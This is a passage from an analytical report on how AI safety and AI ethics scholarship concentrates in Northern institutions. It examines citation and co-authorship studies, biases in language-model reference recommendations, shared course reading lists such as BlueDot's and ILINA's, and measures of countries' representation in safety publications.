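The regional pattern is better documented for AI ethics. Safir and colleagues' *Distributive Epistemic Injustice in AI Ethics* examines nearly 6,000 publications from 1960 to 2024 to see which institutions work together and which works later authors cite together (co-citation). If authors routinely cite a paper from Cambridge alongside one from Stanford, the pair comes to look like the core of the subject, and a newcomer will feel obliged to cite both.

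Gates Cambridge's *Global South voices ‘marginalised in AI Ethics’* (2025), an article from the scholarship programme to which Safir belongs, gives the main figures. The top 50 institutions are in these regions:

| Region | Institutions in the top 50 |
|---|---|
| Europe and North America | 44 |
| Australia | 4 |
| Asia | 2 |
| Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa, the Middle East and North Africa | 0 |

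The 44 institutions include universities, the research divisions of Microsoft and IBM, and public bodies such as the Alan Turing Institute in London. Safir and colleagues conclude that experts in the Global North use citation and collaboration to legitimise their own expertise, and that this results in epistemic injustice for the Global South.

The ranking is good evidence of concentration, but it can understate a region's research when that research is spread across many institutions. If an institution needed 20 papers to reach the top 50, a hundred African universities could publish five papers each, 500 in total, and none would appear. Co-citation can also arise without bias, since authors in Europe and the United States may cite one another because they study the same laws and datasets. To show that these authors unfairly overlook research from the Global South, Safir and colleagues would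 need to compare how often similar papers from different regions are cited.

The numbers do not apply to AI safety, where a ranking would probably include more frontier companies, more non-profit organisations in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and perhaps more Chinese universities. The habits behind the concentration are probably the same, though, because authors in both fields use the same search engines and copy from one another's bibliographies.

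The study also suggests that safety authors may cluster around frontier companies for reasons besides access to models. The leading institutions in AI ethics are overwhelmingly in rich countries, even though a philosopher in Nairobi can write about consent or surveillance without seeing the inside of an unreleased model. As in global health ethics, money and established universities are the more likely cause, and they probably matter in safety too.

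### Who writes papers with whom

Co-authorship also helps new authors enter a literature, because a well-known co-author brings readers. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship between safety and ethics researchers, starting with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove those that were not about either subject. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

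They classified papers as pure safety if they had only safety keywords, pure ethics if they had only ethics keywords, and mixed if they had both. Only 9.5% of papers were mixed. They classified each author the same way, using the keywords from all of that author's papers, and dropped authors with just one paper because the network would otherwise have been too sparse to analyse. Of the remaining 4,564 authors, 27% were pure safety, 22% pure ethics and 51% mixed.

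Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citations because writing a paper together is clear evidence of collaboration, whereas a citation runs in only one direction and may be a compliment, a criticism or a formality. Because of this choice, their study cannot show whether safety researchers read and cite ethics papers without working with their authors.

Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field. This figure apparently leaves out the mixed authors, as some arithmetic shows. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links are with other safety researchers, and that the equivalent figure for ethics is 68.2%. If there are 100 links within safety, the first percentage implies about 36 links between safety and ethics, and the second then implies about 77 links within ethics. The share within one field is therefore:

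(100 + 77) / (100 + 77 + 36) = 83.1%

This matches the published figure when all links to mixed authors are excluded. Mixed authors make up just over half of the network, so the two fields are less separate than 83.1% suggests. However, the mixed group may be too broad, because a safety researcher with ten papers would be included for using one ethics keyword in one of them.

Roytburg and Miller also looked at the researchers who bridge the two fields. For each pair of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, they found the shortest chain of co-authors between them and checked who was on it. They compared the real network with two randomized versions. One kept all the collaborations but shuffled the authors' field labels. The other kept each author's number of co-authors but changed who those co-authors were.

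| Chains that pass through | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| the best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

A few researchers clearly hold the network together, but they do so almost as much when the labels are random, so most of the concentration comes from some researchers having a great many co-authors. Roytburg and Miller warn that the connection between the fields is fragile, because the share for the top 1% falls to zero once the 100 best-connected authors are removed. It also falls to zero in both random versions, so the warning would apply to many networks in which a few members have very many connections.

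Their evidence on distance is more convincing. Only 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random.

The study has no data on countries, but two of its findings matter for researchers in the Global South. Those who work on harms from deployed systems usually count as ethics researchers, so they will tend to be further from the safety network even if they have many co-authors. The network also excludes 78% of authors because they had only one paper. A student whose first publication came from a hackathon project would be excluded too, so the network covers regular contributors and can't show how newcomers enter the field.

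To bring the fields together, Roytburg and Miller propose conference tracks that require technical researchers and social scientists to write papers jointly. This requirement could help a sociologist in Harare who already knows a machine-learning researcher, but it would be another obstacle for one who doesn't, unless the conference also helped people find co-authors.

### Language models that recommend references

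A language model could in principle weaken cumulative advantage, since it can process thousands of papers and has no personal ties to researchers in Berkeley. Recent experiments have had mixed results.

The most careful test is *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small model to imitate a larger one. Each paper had between 50 and 500 citations, so none was obscure or famous. They kept the titles and abstracts but invented new author names, changed the years, and hid the journals and citation counts. They then gave eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic random sets of 30 papers and asked for a short review or position piece citing at most ten. Each model did this 120 times.

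If a model were equally likely to cite every paper, the 12 most-cited papers would receive 15.6% of its citations by chance. They received between 23.3% and 30.2%, depending on the model. Each model left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, although every paper had appeared about 30 times. The models mostly cited the same papers often and left out the same ones, so switching between companies' models would not help an author much. Even the best mixture of models kept 55% of the excess concentration.

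Alemohammad and colleagues gave 53 of the same tasks to eight human experts, whose choices were about as evenly spread as random ones. This suggests that the models' favourites were not simply the best papers. But one expert did 41 of the 53 tasks, so the comparison depends heavily on one person, who may also have chosen with little care. The experts only had to pick papers, while the models had to write, but the concentration persisted when the researchers asked the models for just a list.

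The experiment cannot show whether models favour Northern authors, because all the names were invented and the models were given no institutions. Any preferences were based on the titles and abstracts. If models tend to select topics and phrasing common at famous laboratories, they will put papers from elsewhere at a disadvantage, but Alemohammad and colleagues did not test this. In trials without the limit of ten references, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no clear preferences.

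In the example of the Berkeley and Lagos papers, a preference shared by every model would have an effect like that of the forum post that gave one paper its early lead, but it would reach many more authors. An author who asked a second model to check the first would probably get the same advice.

*Who Gets Recommended?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment that looked at countries directly. The researchers asked versions of ChatGPT, Claude and the Chinese model GLM for 50 important papers and 50 important scholars in each of four areas of AI, then compared the answers with lists they had compiled from citation counts and expert judgement. The models did not recommend significantly more scholars from developed countries than the lists contained. They recommended slightly more from developing countries than the lists did, but the difference could easily be chance.

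This is reassuring about one kind of bias, but the comparison lists consisted of people who were already prominent, so a model that matches them reproduces any inequality they contain. To guard against invented references, Tian and colleagues also treated any recommended paper with fewer than 100 citations as false, so a model would have been penalized for finding an excellent but little-known paper from Dhaka. The study is also unclear about cumulative advantage. In the abstract, Tian and colleagues say the models tended to recommend highly cited papers, but in the results they reject that hypothesis and report that the recommended papers had fewer citations on average than those on the comparison lists.

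A larger set of experiments by Algaba and colleagues found that the models strongly favoured highly cited papers, as well as recent work, short titles and prestigious venues. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises this research and adds that biases by country, gender and ethnicity seemed weaker in the models' lists than in human citations, or even slightly corrected. The models tested so far therefore seem to favour fame more than nationality, but this may make little practical difference to a researcher in Lagos, because a preference for famous papers works against any region that has few of them.

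Models have shown much stronger geographical bias in other tasks. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) tested three small open models on recommending universities. The models named institutions in between 17.4% and 48% of the world's countries. Despite its enormous university system, India scored zero on the study's measure of representation for all three. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) found that language models use less local and less diverse news than search engines do. These tasks differ from choosing references, but the results are a reason to repeat the country test with current models and less famous papers.

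Such a test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could randomly attach a Nairobi or Stanford affiliation to real safety abstracts and see whether a model's choices changed, which would detect a bias about places. They could then remove the affiliations and check whether the model still preferred the abstracts that actually came from Stanford, which would detect a preference for the kind of work that particular places produce.

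### Citation diversity statements

Some authors try to counteract these habits by adding a citation diversity statement, a short paragraph that reports who wrote the works they cite. *Models of communication and control for brain networks*, a neuroscience paper, includes a typical one. Its authors write that they tried to reflect the field's diversity in thought, race, geography, gender and other respects, but they report only gender, which they estimated from first names. Of the works they cited, 56.4% had men as both first and last author, and 7.7% had women in both positions.

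*Harnessing Biomaterials for Immunomodulatory-Driven Tissue Engineering* also reports authors' ethnicity, predicted partly from names. White authors were both first and last on 38% of the works, and authors of colour on 31%. The authors warn that a name may not reveal a person's ethnicity and that their method cannot account for Indigenous or mixed-race authors.

Neither statement includes the countries where the cited authors work. In AI safety, country would be easier to report than ethnicity because papers usually list affiliations. Affiliations would still not show which authors had moved from another country.

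The argument for these statements is that most bias in a bibliography is probably accidental. An author who has relied on colleagues and search rankings may not notice that all their references come from four cities until they have to count. If they count early enough, they can search again, perhaps by region or language, and read what they find. Basaraba reports similar advice from Shannon Mason and Margaret Merga, who encourage researchers to look beyond top-ranked journals and to cite work from other countries and in other languages. This takes little effort, and it could give the Lagos paper its second or third citation, at the stage when one more makes the most difference.

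Critics object that statements encourage token citations. Just before a deadline, an author can improve the percentages by adding six references from African universities to a sentence that already has ten. Duede's finding that researchers tend to discover less-cited papers late and skim them makes this more plausible. The cited authors would benefit because databases count token citations like any others, but their ideas would not affect the paper. For example, a safety researcher could list the paper by Banerjee and colleagues among twenty examples of "multilingual work" without reading it or using its finding, that safeguards weaken in mixed Hindi and English, to test a model.

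Basaraba also describes a deeper objection from Maria do Mar Pereira, who argues that the same scholar can be privileged in one setting and marginal in another. A professor at a leading university in Delhi may have far more influence than a temporary lecturer in Ohio, yet a count by country would reward citing the professor. Pereira wants people to ask more questions about power in each case rather than stop trying to cite more fairly. This is sensible advice for an individual author, but a journal would struggle to make it a rule.

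Neither published statement shows that counting changed what the authors cited, because neither describes the bibliography before the count. Their percentages are also hard to interpret without knowing how many of each field's papers men and women write. If 70% of the relevant papers had men as first and last authors, 56.4% would suggest a real effort to cite women, but if only 40% did, the same 56.4% would suggest the opposite. A journal could test the practice by asking a random half of its authors for a statement when they start writing, then comparing the two groups' final reference lists. It could also check whether any added references appear in the argument or only in a list of other people's work.

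## How courses and reading lists are chosen and copied

Someone else usually picks the first AI safety papers a person reads, so course designers influence what their students later know and cite. Many introductory AI safety courses derive from the same reading list.

### From a Cambridge reading group to BlueDot Impact

In 2020, people who wanted to learn about alignment were usually told to read everything on the Alignment Forum or talk to researchers. Beginners couldn't tell which forum posts mattered, and many people were too shy to ask an expert a basic question. A reading group in Cambridge, England, kept losing newcomers who couldn't follow the papers. Dewi Erwan, of Effective Altruism Cambridge, worked with Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge, to plan an introductory course that became AGI Safety Fundamentals. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence,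 means AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks.) The course moved online because of the pandemic, and 230 people from around the world applied for the second round.

Ngo compiled and updated the list. A version from late 2022 involves about two hours of preparation a week, followed by a discussion in a group of four to six people. After an optional week on machine learning, the first three weeks contain 14 core readings, seven of them by Ngo, Paul Christiano or Jacob Steinhardt. The field was tiny, and teachers in any subject assign their own work when they think it explains something best.

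The list also changed when people complained. A participant in the first round noticed that the required readings on misalignment all assumed an AGI would have large-scale goals. Ngo agreed that the course should question this, said a good reading was hard to find, and added a report by Joe Carlsmith. This improved the list, but the complaint came from someone who had taken the course, and Ngo could choose only from works he knew about.

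BlueDot Impact took over the course. Reynolds's *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* describes the organisation as a spin-out of Effective Altruism Cambridge. It is now based in London, with an office in San Francisco, and its courses are free. According to its course page, *Technical AI Safety*, it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022 and raised $71 million. In an older description, both figures were half as large. BlueDot Impact calls its courses the "main entry point" into the field, which is a promotional claim but a believable one. The number of people trained doesn't show where they live or how many went on to do research.

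### Why groups copy a list

Student groups started using the list early. *AI safety university groups*, a forum post for organisers, names nine groups that ran AGI Safety Fundamentals in one semester, including those at Oxford, Stanford, Harvard and Mila in Montreal. All nine were in Britain, the United States or Canada. HAIST, a student group at Harvard, used a version that Sam Marks had adapted from Ngo's. Northwestern University's *Spring 2025 AI Safety Fellowship* (2025) took most of its material from BlueDot. TAISI, a group in Toronto, describes its readings as "(almost) a copy" of BlueDot's alignment curriculum.

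Organisers copy reading lists mainly to save time. In *I made an AI safety fellowship*, volunteers in Christchurch, New Zealand, report spending about 150 hours on an eight-week course for around nine people, even though BlueDot Impact had supplied the materials. Choosing the readings themselves would have taken longer and required somebody who already knew the field. BlueDot makes copying easy, and its *Running versions of our courses* includes a sample advertisement in which an imaginary college society tells students that it will follow BlueDot's curriculum. ENAIS (2025), a European network of safety groups, offers local organisers ready-made curricula, templates and training for discussion leaders.

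A familiar course is also worth more to the student because other groups recognize it. MAIA, a student group at MIT, expects applicants to have completed AI Safety Fundamentals, the later name of the course, or have equivalent experience. AI Safety UCI, at the University of California, Irvine, considers people for membership if they have completed BlueDot's course. Someone who took a locally designed course in Accra could still apply to either group, but would have to explain what it covered.

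As a result, some works have lasted a long time or travelled a long way.

| Work | Place in Ngo's 2022 list | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| *A short introduction to machine learning* (Ngo) | Core reading, optional first week | First session at Irvine, 2026 |
| *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Ajeya Cotra) | Further reading, week 2 | First unit of BlueDot's technical course |
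| *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (Ngo and others) | Core reading, week 2 | First mandatory reading on AI risk at ILINA, a programme with Kenyan roots |

Copying gives these works an advantage unrelated to their quality, though they may also have lasted because they are good. If ten groups adopt a list, each paper on it gains ten sets of readers, while an equally good paper that the compiler never saw gains none, even though no group rejected it. An outsider who later finds the same titles on ten lists may think that ten people independently judged them to be the best.

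A copied course can still change. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) keeps the old name but covers models that can detect when they are being tested, American export controls on chips, and liability law. Organisers update their lists quickly when the research community they follow produces something new, but they have less reason to look outside that community.

CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, publishes an open textbook, the AI Safety Atlas, which competes with BlueDot's curriculum. CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses* lists groups that have taught from the Atlas, including AI Safety India, a Latin American group and a Russian-speaking one. One international round had 236 participants in more than 30 countries. ENAIS uses the Atlas for its technical track and BlueDot's readings for governance. A student in India can therefore choose between a textbook from France and a reading list from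 London, and had less choice in 2021. The people who choose the readings are based in far fewer countries than the students.

### A canon built partly from four lists

Reading lists also affect research about the field. In 2026, social science doctoral students at Columbia University published *What holds AI safety together?*, a study of who writes papers with whom in AI safety. They wanted a set of papers that practitioners would recognise as the canon, so they built one by hand. They started with landmark papers, then followed discussions on X, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and searched for the work of prominent researchers. They checked the result against four expert lists:

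- LessWrong's "Best Of" posts on AI safety
- the recommended materials of CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley
- Boaz Barak's AI safety syllabus at Harvard
- the references in a textbook by Dan Hendrycks

The result was 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

The students linked any two people who had written a paper together. Because a paper with many authors creates a great many links, they made each of its links weaker:

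weight of a link between two co-authors = 1 / √(number of authors − 1)

On a paper with two authors the link has a weight of 1, and on a paper with ten authors each link has a weight of one third. Links between institutions depend on how many authors each one contributed:

weight of a link between institutions A and B = ln(1 + authors from A × authors from B)

If a paper has five authors from each of two institutions, the weight is ln 26, or about 3.3. If it has nine from one and one from the other, the weight is ln 10, or about 2.3, because having only one author from an institution suggests a weaker partnership.

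More than 95% of the authors belong to one connected network. Fewer than 10% list different affiliations on different papers, but they make up over 60% of the top quarter of authors ranked by how often they lie on the shortest paths between others. Most of them changed employers in mid-career. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers, but elite universities rank much higher on a measure that rewards having well-connected partners. Institutions showed almost no preference for partners of their own type, such as companies for other companies. They scored 0.087 on a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means working only with their own type.

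A researcher who wants to enter this network may do better to find a co-author at a well-connected university than at a frontier company. However, one reader pointed out that fellowship programmes take their mentors from universities and companies, and the students replied that fellows may also list their graduate school as their affiliation. Either practice could make universities look more central than they are.

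Other readers objected to the selection. One thought 200 papers was too few, since MATS, a mentoring programme for safety researchers, had contributed to about 185, and adding the papers listed by similar organisations would bring the total to perhaps 400 or 500. Another noted that about 5,000 papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* alone, and wanted the students to state plainly that they had used what four particular sources treat as canon. The students answered that every hand-picked sample reflects someone's opinions, that selecting by keyword would have distorted the picture of a field with so many kinds of participant, and that they plan to test a larger set.

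Their choice suits their purpose, because a canon is whatever practitioners treat as one. But all four lists come from the San Francisco Bay Area or Harvard, so it would be a mistake to conclude from these 200 papers that researchers in the Global South contribute little to AI safety. A good paper from Dhaka had little chance of being included if none of the four compilers had read it and nobody thought to search for its author. The count of 363 institutions can also overstate the breadth of the lists, because one author on one paper is enough to add an institution.

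People who compile reading lists sometimes state the lists' limits. Redwood Research's *AI Futurism Reading List* explains that it reflects its compiler's personal opinions, concentrates on what Redwood works on, and isn't meant to be comprehensive. Such a warning is easily lost when another group copies only the titles.

### Coding a reading list by affiliation

For a podcast series called *Citing Africa*, Tin Hinane El Kadi and Laura Mann of the London School of Economics (LSE) used a simple method to check where the authors on development studies reading lists worked. They saved each list in Zotero, a program for managing references, and exported it to a spreadsheet. Then they looked up each author's institution, department and country. They scored a reading 1 if its author was based in Africa and 0 if not. For joint papers, they recorded only the first three authors.

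Authors based outside Africa made up between 73.2% and 100% of the authors on the reading lists, with the lowest share at a South African university. At a leading British university, one of 274 assigned readings was by an author at an African institution. Lecturers at African universities raised the share of Africa-based authors by assigning their own and their colleagues' papers, but seldom assigned work from other African countries.

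The LSE researchers found it harder to get the reading lists than to code them. They emailed dozens of lecturers, but only three agreed to help, one each in South Africa, Ghana and Sudan. They then asked students, and ended up with lists from five universities in Britain, two in South Africa, one in Ghana and one in Sudan. They got none from Kenya, and say their results don't generalise. Affiliations were also hard to code, because some scholars had published while working in Europe or the United States and later moved to African universities.

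### Coding the ILINA syllabus

ILINA publishes its seminar syllabus, so anyone can try the method on a course from Kenya. Abungu's *ILINA 4.0. Seminar Schedule & Syllabus* sets out 12 weeks of classes. The first two weeks introduce computers and AI through videos, Weeks 3 to 9 cover AI safety governance, and the last three teach research skills. The governance weeks have 21 mandatory items in total (3, 4, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 3 per week).

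The syllabus gives names but not affiliations, and the LSE method needs a few additional rules to produce a figure for the whole Global South:

- An item counts as Southern if any of its first three authors worked in the Global South when it came out.
- A law or an organisation's report counts by where the institution is based.
- Several articles of one law, assigned together, count as one item.
- Doubtful cases count only towards the high figure.

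Eighteen of the 21 items come from North America or Europe, and the other three are doubtful cases. The eighteen include a British government paper, a journalist's critique of Google, two sets of articles from the European Union's AI Act, and a lawyer's account of a Canadian case in which an airline's chatbot misled a passenger.

| Item | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| Druzin and others on countries' duty to regulate AI | The authors work at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, and lists of the Global South differ on Hong Kong |
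| Vasudevan on legal liability for AI accidents | A Canadian think tank published it, but Vasudevan has also worked at a research organisation in India |
| Jarvis's review of research on governing computing power | It is a LessWrong post, and these don't list affiliations |

No item has an author who clearly worked at an African institution, so the low figure is 0 of 21. The high figure is 3 of 21, or 14%. With so few items, small decisions change these figures a lot. The paper in which Abungu and colleagues argue that Global South countries should care about highly capable AI is only a suggested reading in Week 3. If it replaced one of the mandatory items, the low figure would rise to 5%. Counting the research classes would also add an African author, since Week 10 requires a guide to the research process by Abungu. That fits the LSE finding that African lecturers often supply the African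 readings themselves.

A programme that trains African researchers therefore assigns almost nothing by people working in Africa. Abungu tells participants that "we will most frequently refer to the US and the EU".

There are good reasons for this choice. The course covers what Abungu considers the most consequential proposals, company commitments and laws of the past two or three years, and most of these came from the places where companies build frontier AI or from the European Union. A Kenyan official who wants to influence those companies has to know the rules they already follow, and so does a graduate applying for a policy job in London. The choice also fits the earlier work of Abungu and colleagues, who doubted that national rules in the Global South would protect people from systems built elsewhere. If ILINA had replaced the AI Act with a survey of African strategy documents, its participants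 might have been less prepared for the debates they were training to join.

The choice also means that no mandatory item is about an African law, court or regulator, so participants could finish the seminar able to discuss Article 53 of the AI Act but not what a Kenyan regulator could do about a harmful chatbot. Class discussion may fill part of this gap, since Abungu lists fairness and geopolitics among the questions that run through the course. ILINA's team also offers ten optional sessions on subjects such as moving abroad for work. A count of readings measures whose writing a course assigns, but it leaves out whose knowledge students encounter in these discussions and sessions.

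### Nigeria's APEx

AI Safety Hub NG, in Nigeria, runs the *APEx Programme*, a free online course for Nigerian and African students with an optional preparatory week and four main weeks. The first main week covers gaps in African AI governance and who is represented in the field, alongside technical alignment. In the remaining weeks, students compare careers, assess their own skills, and write and present a plan for getting into AI safety. The most successful students get referrals to fellowships and other organisations.

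AI Safety Hub NG's APEx course has an African framing, but many of its readings probably aren't African. It draws on BlueDot, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and 80,000 Hours, a British careers organisation, as well as academic and policy sources. Only enrolled students get the weekly reading documents, so outsiders can't code them as they can ILINA's. Judging by what AI Safety Hub NG publishes, APEx uses largely familiar material to discuss what someone in Nigeria could contribute, while ILINA goes much deeper into the laws and policies of richer countries. APEx also has less room for both because it lasts only four or five weeks, compared with ILINA's 12.

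In *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy course*, a Nigerian microbiologist who took the course praises it for making people plan a project, but finds a "structural blind spot" in discussions of AGI strategy, which often assume strong institutions and reliable infrastructure. Many places in Nigeria have no wastewater system to monitor for new diseases, so the microbiologist planned a mobile laboratory that would travel between rural communities, taking and sequencing samples. Nobody in biosecurity had yet shown interest in the idea.

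This is one person's experience, and the idea may have flaws that a specialist would see at once. But it shows how local knowledge can enter a course that has no local readings, and how that knowledge can be lost, because a student's project doesn't normally become a reading for the next group.

### What neighbouring courses assign

University courses on AI ethics offer a comparison because their teachers are usually academics who write their own syllabi. Before the current wave of language models, Raji, Scheuerman and Amironesei (2021) surveyed 254 of these courses at 132 universities for *You Can't Sit With Us*. Full syllabi were available for 84. They excluded three others that were not in English, a small example of how language limits what such reviews can find.

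Raji and colleagues found that courses stayed within their own disciplines. Those in the humanities and social sciences often assigned *Algorithms of Oppression* by Safiya Umoja Noble and *Automating Inequality* by Virginia Eubanks. Computer science courses tended to assign textbooks on professional ethics and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a chapter of which was also a core reading on Ngo's list. The researchers call this exclusionary pedagogy because it teaches computing students to approach ethical problems with computing methods and to ignore knowledge from other disciplines.

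Their evidence concerns disciplines rather than countries, but the choice of disciplines also affects whose perspectives a course includes. Interviews with data workers or welfare claimants mostly appear in social science, so a course that assigns only technical papers will leave out most of that research, wherever its authors live.

In *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education*, Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) examined how 24 syllabi from 16 American institutions addressed justice. They wrote a rubric with 20 criteria, each scored from 0 to 3, and used a small OpenAI model to apply it. The courses covered justice and the questioning of colonial structures less than the other themes. The most common main text, Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, appeared in only four courses, and the next most common appeared in three.

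The scores should be treated with caution because they came from a model playing four roles, including a lecturer and a head of department. It gave lower scores as head of department. Andrews and colleagues suggest that real heads of department may notice justice less, but a model playing that role is poor evidence of how they think. At one stage the model also invented syllabi, so the researchers checked its counts by hand.

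In this sample, teachers of AI ethics mostly chose different books as their main texts, whereas many AI safety groups have started from the same reading list. This may be because university lecturers have paid time to prepare a course and volunteer organisers don't, but the samples are too different to show how much of the contrast this explains. If time is the reason, paying organisers to find new readings might increase variety more than criticising them for copying.

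Courses in the Global South don't necessarily teach ideas from the Global South. *AI Ethics Education in India* (Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi, 2025) examined 3,395 computing syllabi found on the websites of the country's 100 top-ranked engineering institutions. Only 75, or 2.2%, included substantial AI ethics content, and 60% of those gave it a single session. Privacy, law and data governance appeared in 42% of the 75 courses, AI safety and robustness in 16% (about 12 courses), and social impact and justice in 8%.

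Mittal and colleagues looked for ethical content that courses hadn't labelled as ethics by searching for themes that are also standard in American and European teaching, such as fairness, privacy and human rights. A class on caste in hiring software would probably count under fairness, but an Indian approach to ethics that used different terms might not be counted. The study is therefore better at showing how far Indian courses cover internationally standard themes than at detecting local ones.

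*How AI Ethics is Taught* (Aljedaani and Parthasarathy, 2026) found AI ethics in 83 of 955 American syllabi, or 8.7%, and in a smaller share of Indian ones. This difference does not show that India lags behind the United States, because the American sample contained only courses related to AI, while the Indian one covered computing in general, including many courses with no reason to mention AI. In both countries, most of the courses that covered AI ethics spent only one or two sessions on it.

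### Making room for other readings

Organisers who want different readings can start from the Global Majority Research Committee's *Foundational Reading List* (2024), which has 11 items for people new to trust and safety, the work of protecting users of online platforms from abuse. It begins with an essay by Shahidul Alam on the term "Majority World", then covers digital colonialism, online harassment in different countries, and content moderation in languages with little training data. It also links to a larger archive.

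The Global Majority Research Committee's reading list couldn't replace a course on frontier safety, because none of its 11 items is mainly about misalignment or loss of control. It also wouldn't do especially well under the LSE method, because at least five of the items have lead authors who worked at Cornell, Michigan, Georgia Tech, Oxford or a think tank in Washington. The committee chose works about the Majority World, which is a different aim from choosing works written there. A course organiser has to decide which of the two their course lacks.

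Adding a reading to a course also means removing something else. The readings and videos in the first unit of BlueDot's technical course take 1 hour 50 minutes, according to BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1*, so a 30-minute paper would use more than a quarter of the time. An organiser could make room by dropping one of two overlapping resources, one on reward hacking and the other on specification gaming, a broader term for the same kind of failure. But a beginner may need both, because one seems to explain the idea and the other seems to show it happening in recent models.

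Some changes would be less disruptive. In a later unit of BlueDot Impact's course, students choose one of four one-hour options on how a company tests for safety: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. BlueDot could add a fifth option on testing models in several languages, using the review by Banerjee and colleagues or the Brazilian test MiJaBench. Students would keep their existing options and wouldn't have to read more. For a governance course, the short commentaries in the Brookings series that Okolo introduced would fit into a crowded week.

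ILINA's participants can easily skip the paper by Abungu and colleagues because it is optional. Making it mandatory would mean removing one of the three current items in Week 3: Ngo's paper on misalignment, the British government's summary of risks, or a list of ten arguments that AI threatens human existence. The last two overlap, so losing one might do little harm. Participants would instead read an argument about their own countries, written partly by people who were then at ILINA.

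Defenders of the present lists can reply that a reading should be chosen for what it teaches, whoever wrote it. That standard is fair, and organisers could test new readings against it. BlueDot Impact runs many discussion groups at once, so it could assign a paper on multilingual safeguards to a random half of them. At the end, every student would plan a safety test for a chatbot about to launch in India, and examiners who didn't know which groups had read the paper would mark the plans. If students who had read it were much more likely to test prompts that mix Hindi and English, the paper would be worth 30 minutes of students' time.

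## Measuring under-representation in authorship and citations

The LSE researchers' method of counting authors on reading lists also works for research papers, and databases hold enough papers to compare whole countries. But it is hard to decide what to compare the counts with. A simple count can't show whether a country has few well-known safety papers because its researchers write few, because readers overlook the ones they write, or because people in the field classify their work under another subject.

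### Shares of authors

The most basic measure is a group's share of authors:

share of authors = authors from the group / all authors

*Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) examined 692 papers on bias in AI, 48.7% of which had first authors in the United States. Which country ranked second depends on whether one counts authors or papers. China had more authors than the United Kingdom (241 against 183), but the United Kingdom had more papers (79 against 60) because its teams were smaller.

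The paper by Shrestha and colleagues illustrates how counting rules affect credit. Three of its five authors list only a research centre in Nepal, one lists institutions in India, and one lists both the Nepali centre and MIT.

| Rule | Nepal | India | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit the first author's country | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Give every country on the paper full credit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Divide one credit among authors and their affiliations | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

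Under the full-credit rule, if an author in Nepal lists a second affiliation in the United States, both countries receive the same credit. The rule can also overstate the role of poorer countries, since a Kenyan data collector named fifteenth on a Stanford paper earns Kenya a full credit. The first-author rule is a better guide to who led the research, because the full-credit rule measures who took part.

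### Representation ratios

A share of 4% may be large or small, depending on the size of the group. The representation ratio takes this into account:

representation ratio = group's share of the outcome / group's share of the baseline

A ratio of 1 means that the group has a share of the outcome in proportion to its size. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) publishes figures on English-language AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024 and matching figures for AI research as a whole. It counts each article in full for every country listed on it. The population shares below are approximate.

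| Country | World population | All AI articles | Safety articles | Highly cited safety articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4% | 14% | 21% | 30% |
| China | 17% | 25% | 12% | 16% |
| India | 18% | 10% | 4% | 2% |

India's share of safety articles is about 0.2 times its share of world population and 0.4 times its share of AI articles. Changing the baseline from population to AI articles lowers the ratio for the United States from about 5 to 1.5, and for China from 0.7 to 0.5.

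The second baseline is the better one for people who think safety authors naturally cluster around AI research. On that baseline, China and India still produce less than half the expected number of safety articles, and Japan falls short by roughly as much. Safety makes up 1.2% of India's AI articles, 1.5% of China's and 1.6% of Japan's, compared with 4.5% of those from the United States. Poverty and colonial history can't be the whole explanation if Japan has the same pattern.

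Population is the better baseline for asking whether people everywhere have a fair chance to contribute. A count of researchers falls between population and a count of existing safety papers. It adjusts for differences in the size of university systems but not for the reasons behind them. Each narrower baseline leaves out an earlier inequality. For example, comparing India's highly cited safety papers only with its other safety papers leaves out everyone who never had the chance to write one.

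Changing the baseline can reverse a pattern. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) found that the countries with the highest rates of AI use in scientific research per person were mostly rich, but that some countries in the Global South used AI in a larger share of their own research.

### Highly cited safety papers

According to ETO's instructions, its table of highly cited articles covers the most-cited 10% from each publication year. The published percentages fit this description, since they imply about 56,000 safety articles, of which about 5,560 are highly cited. If citations were unrelated to country, roughly 10% of each country's articles would be highly cited.

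| Country | Safety articles | Highly cited | Rate in safety | Rate in all AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 1,643 | 13.9% | 16.4% |
| China | 6,772 | 916 | 13.5% | 13.0% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 264 | 10.2% | 12.8% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 313 | 12.7% | 18.2% |
| India | 2,327 | 100 | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 209 | 14.1% | 16.1% |
| Italy | 1,047 | 100 | 9.6% | 13.1% |

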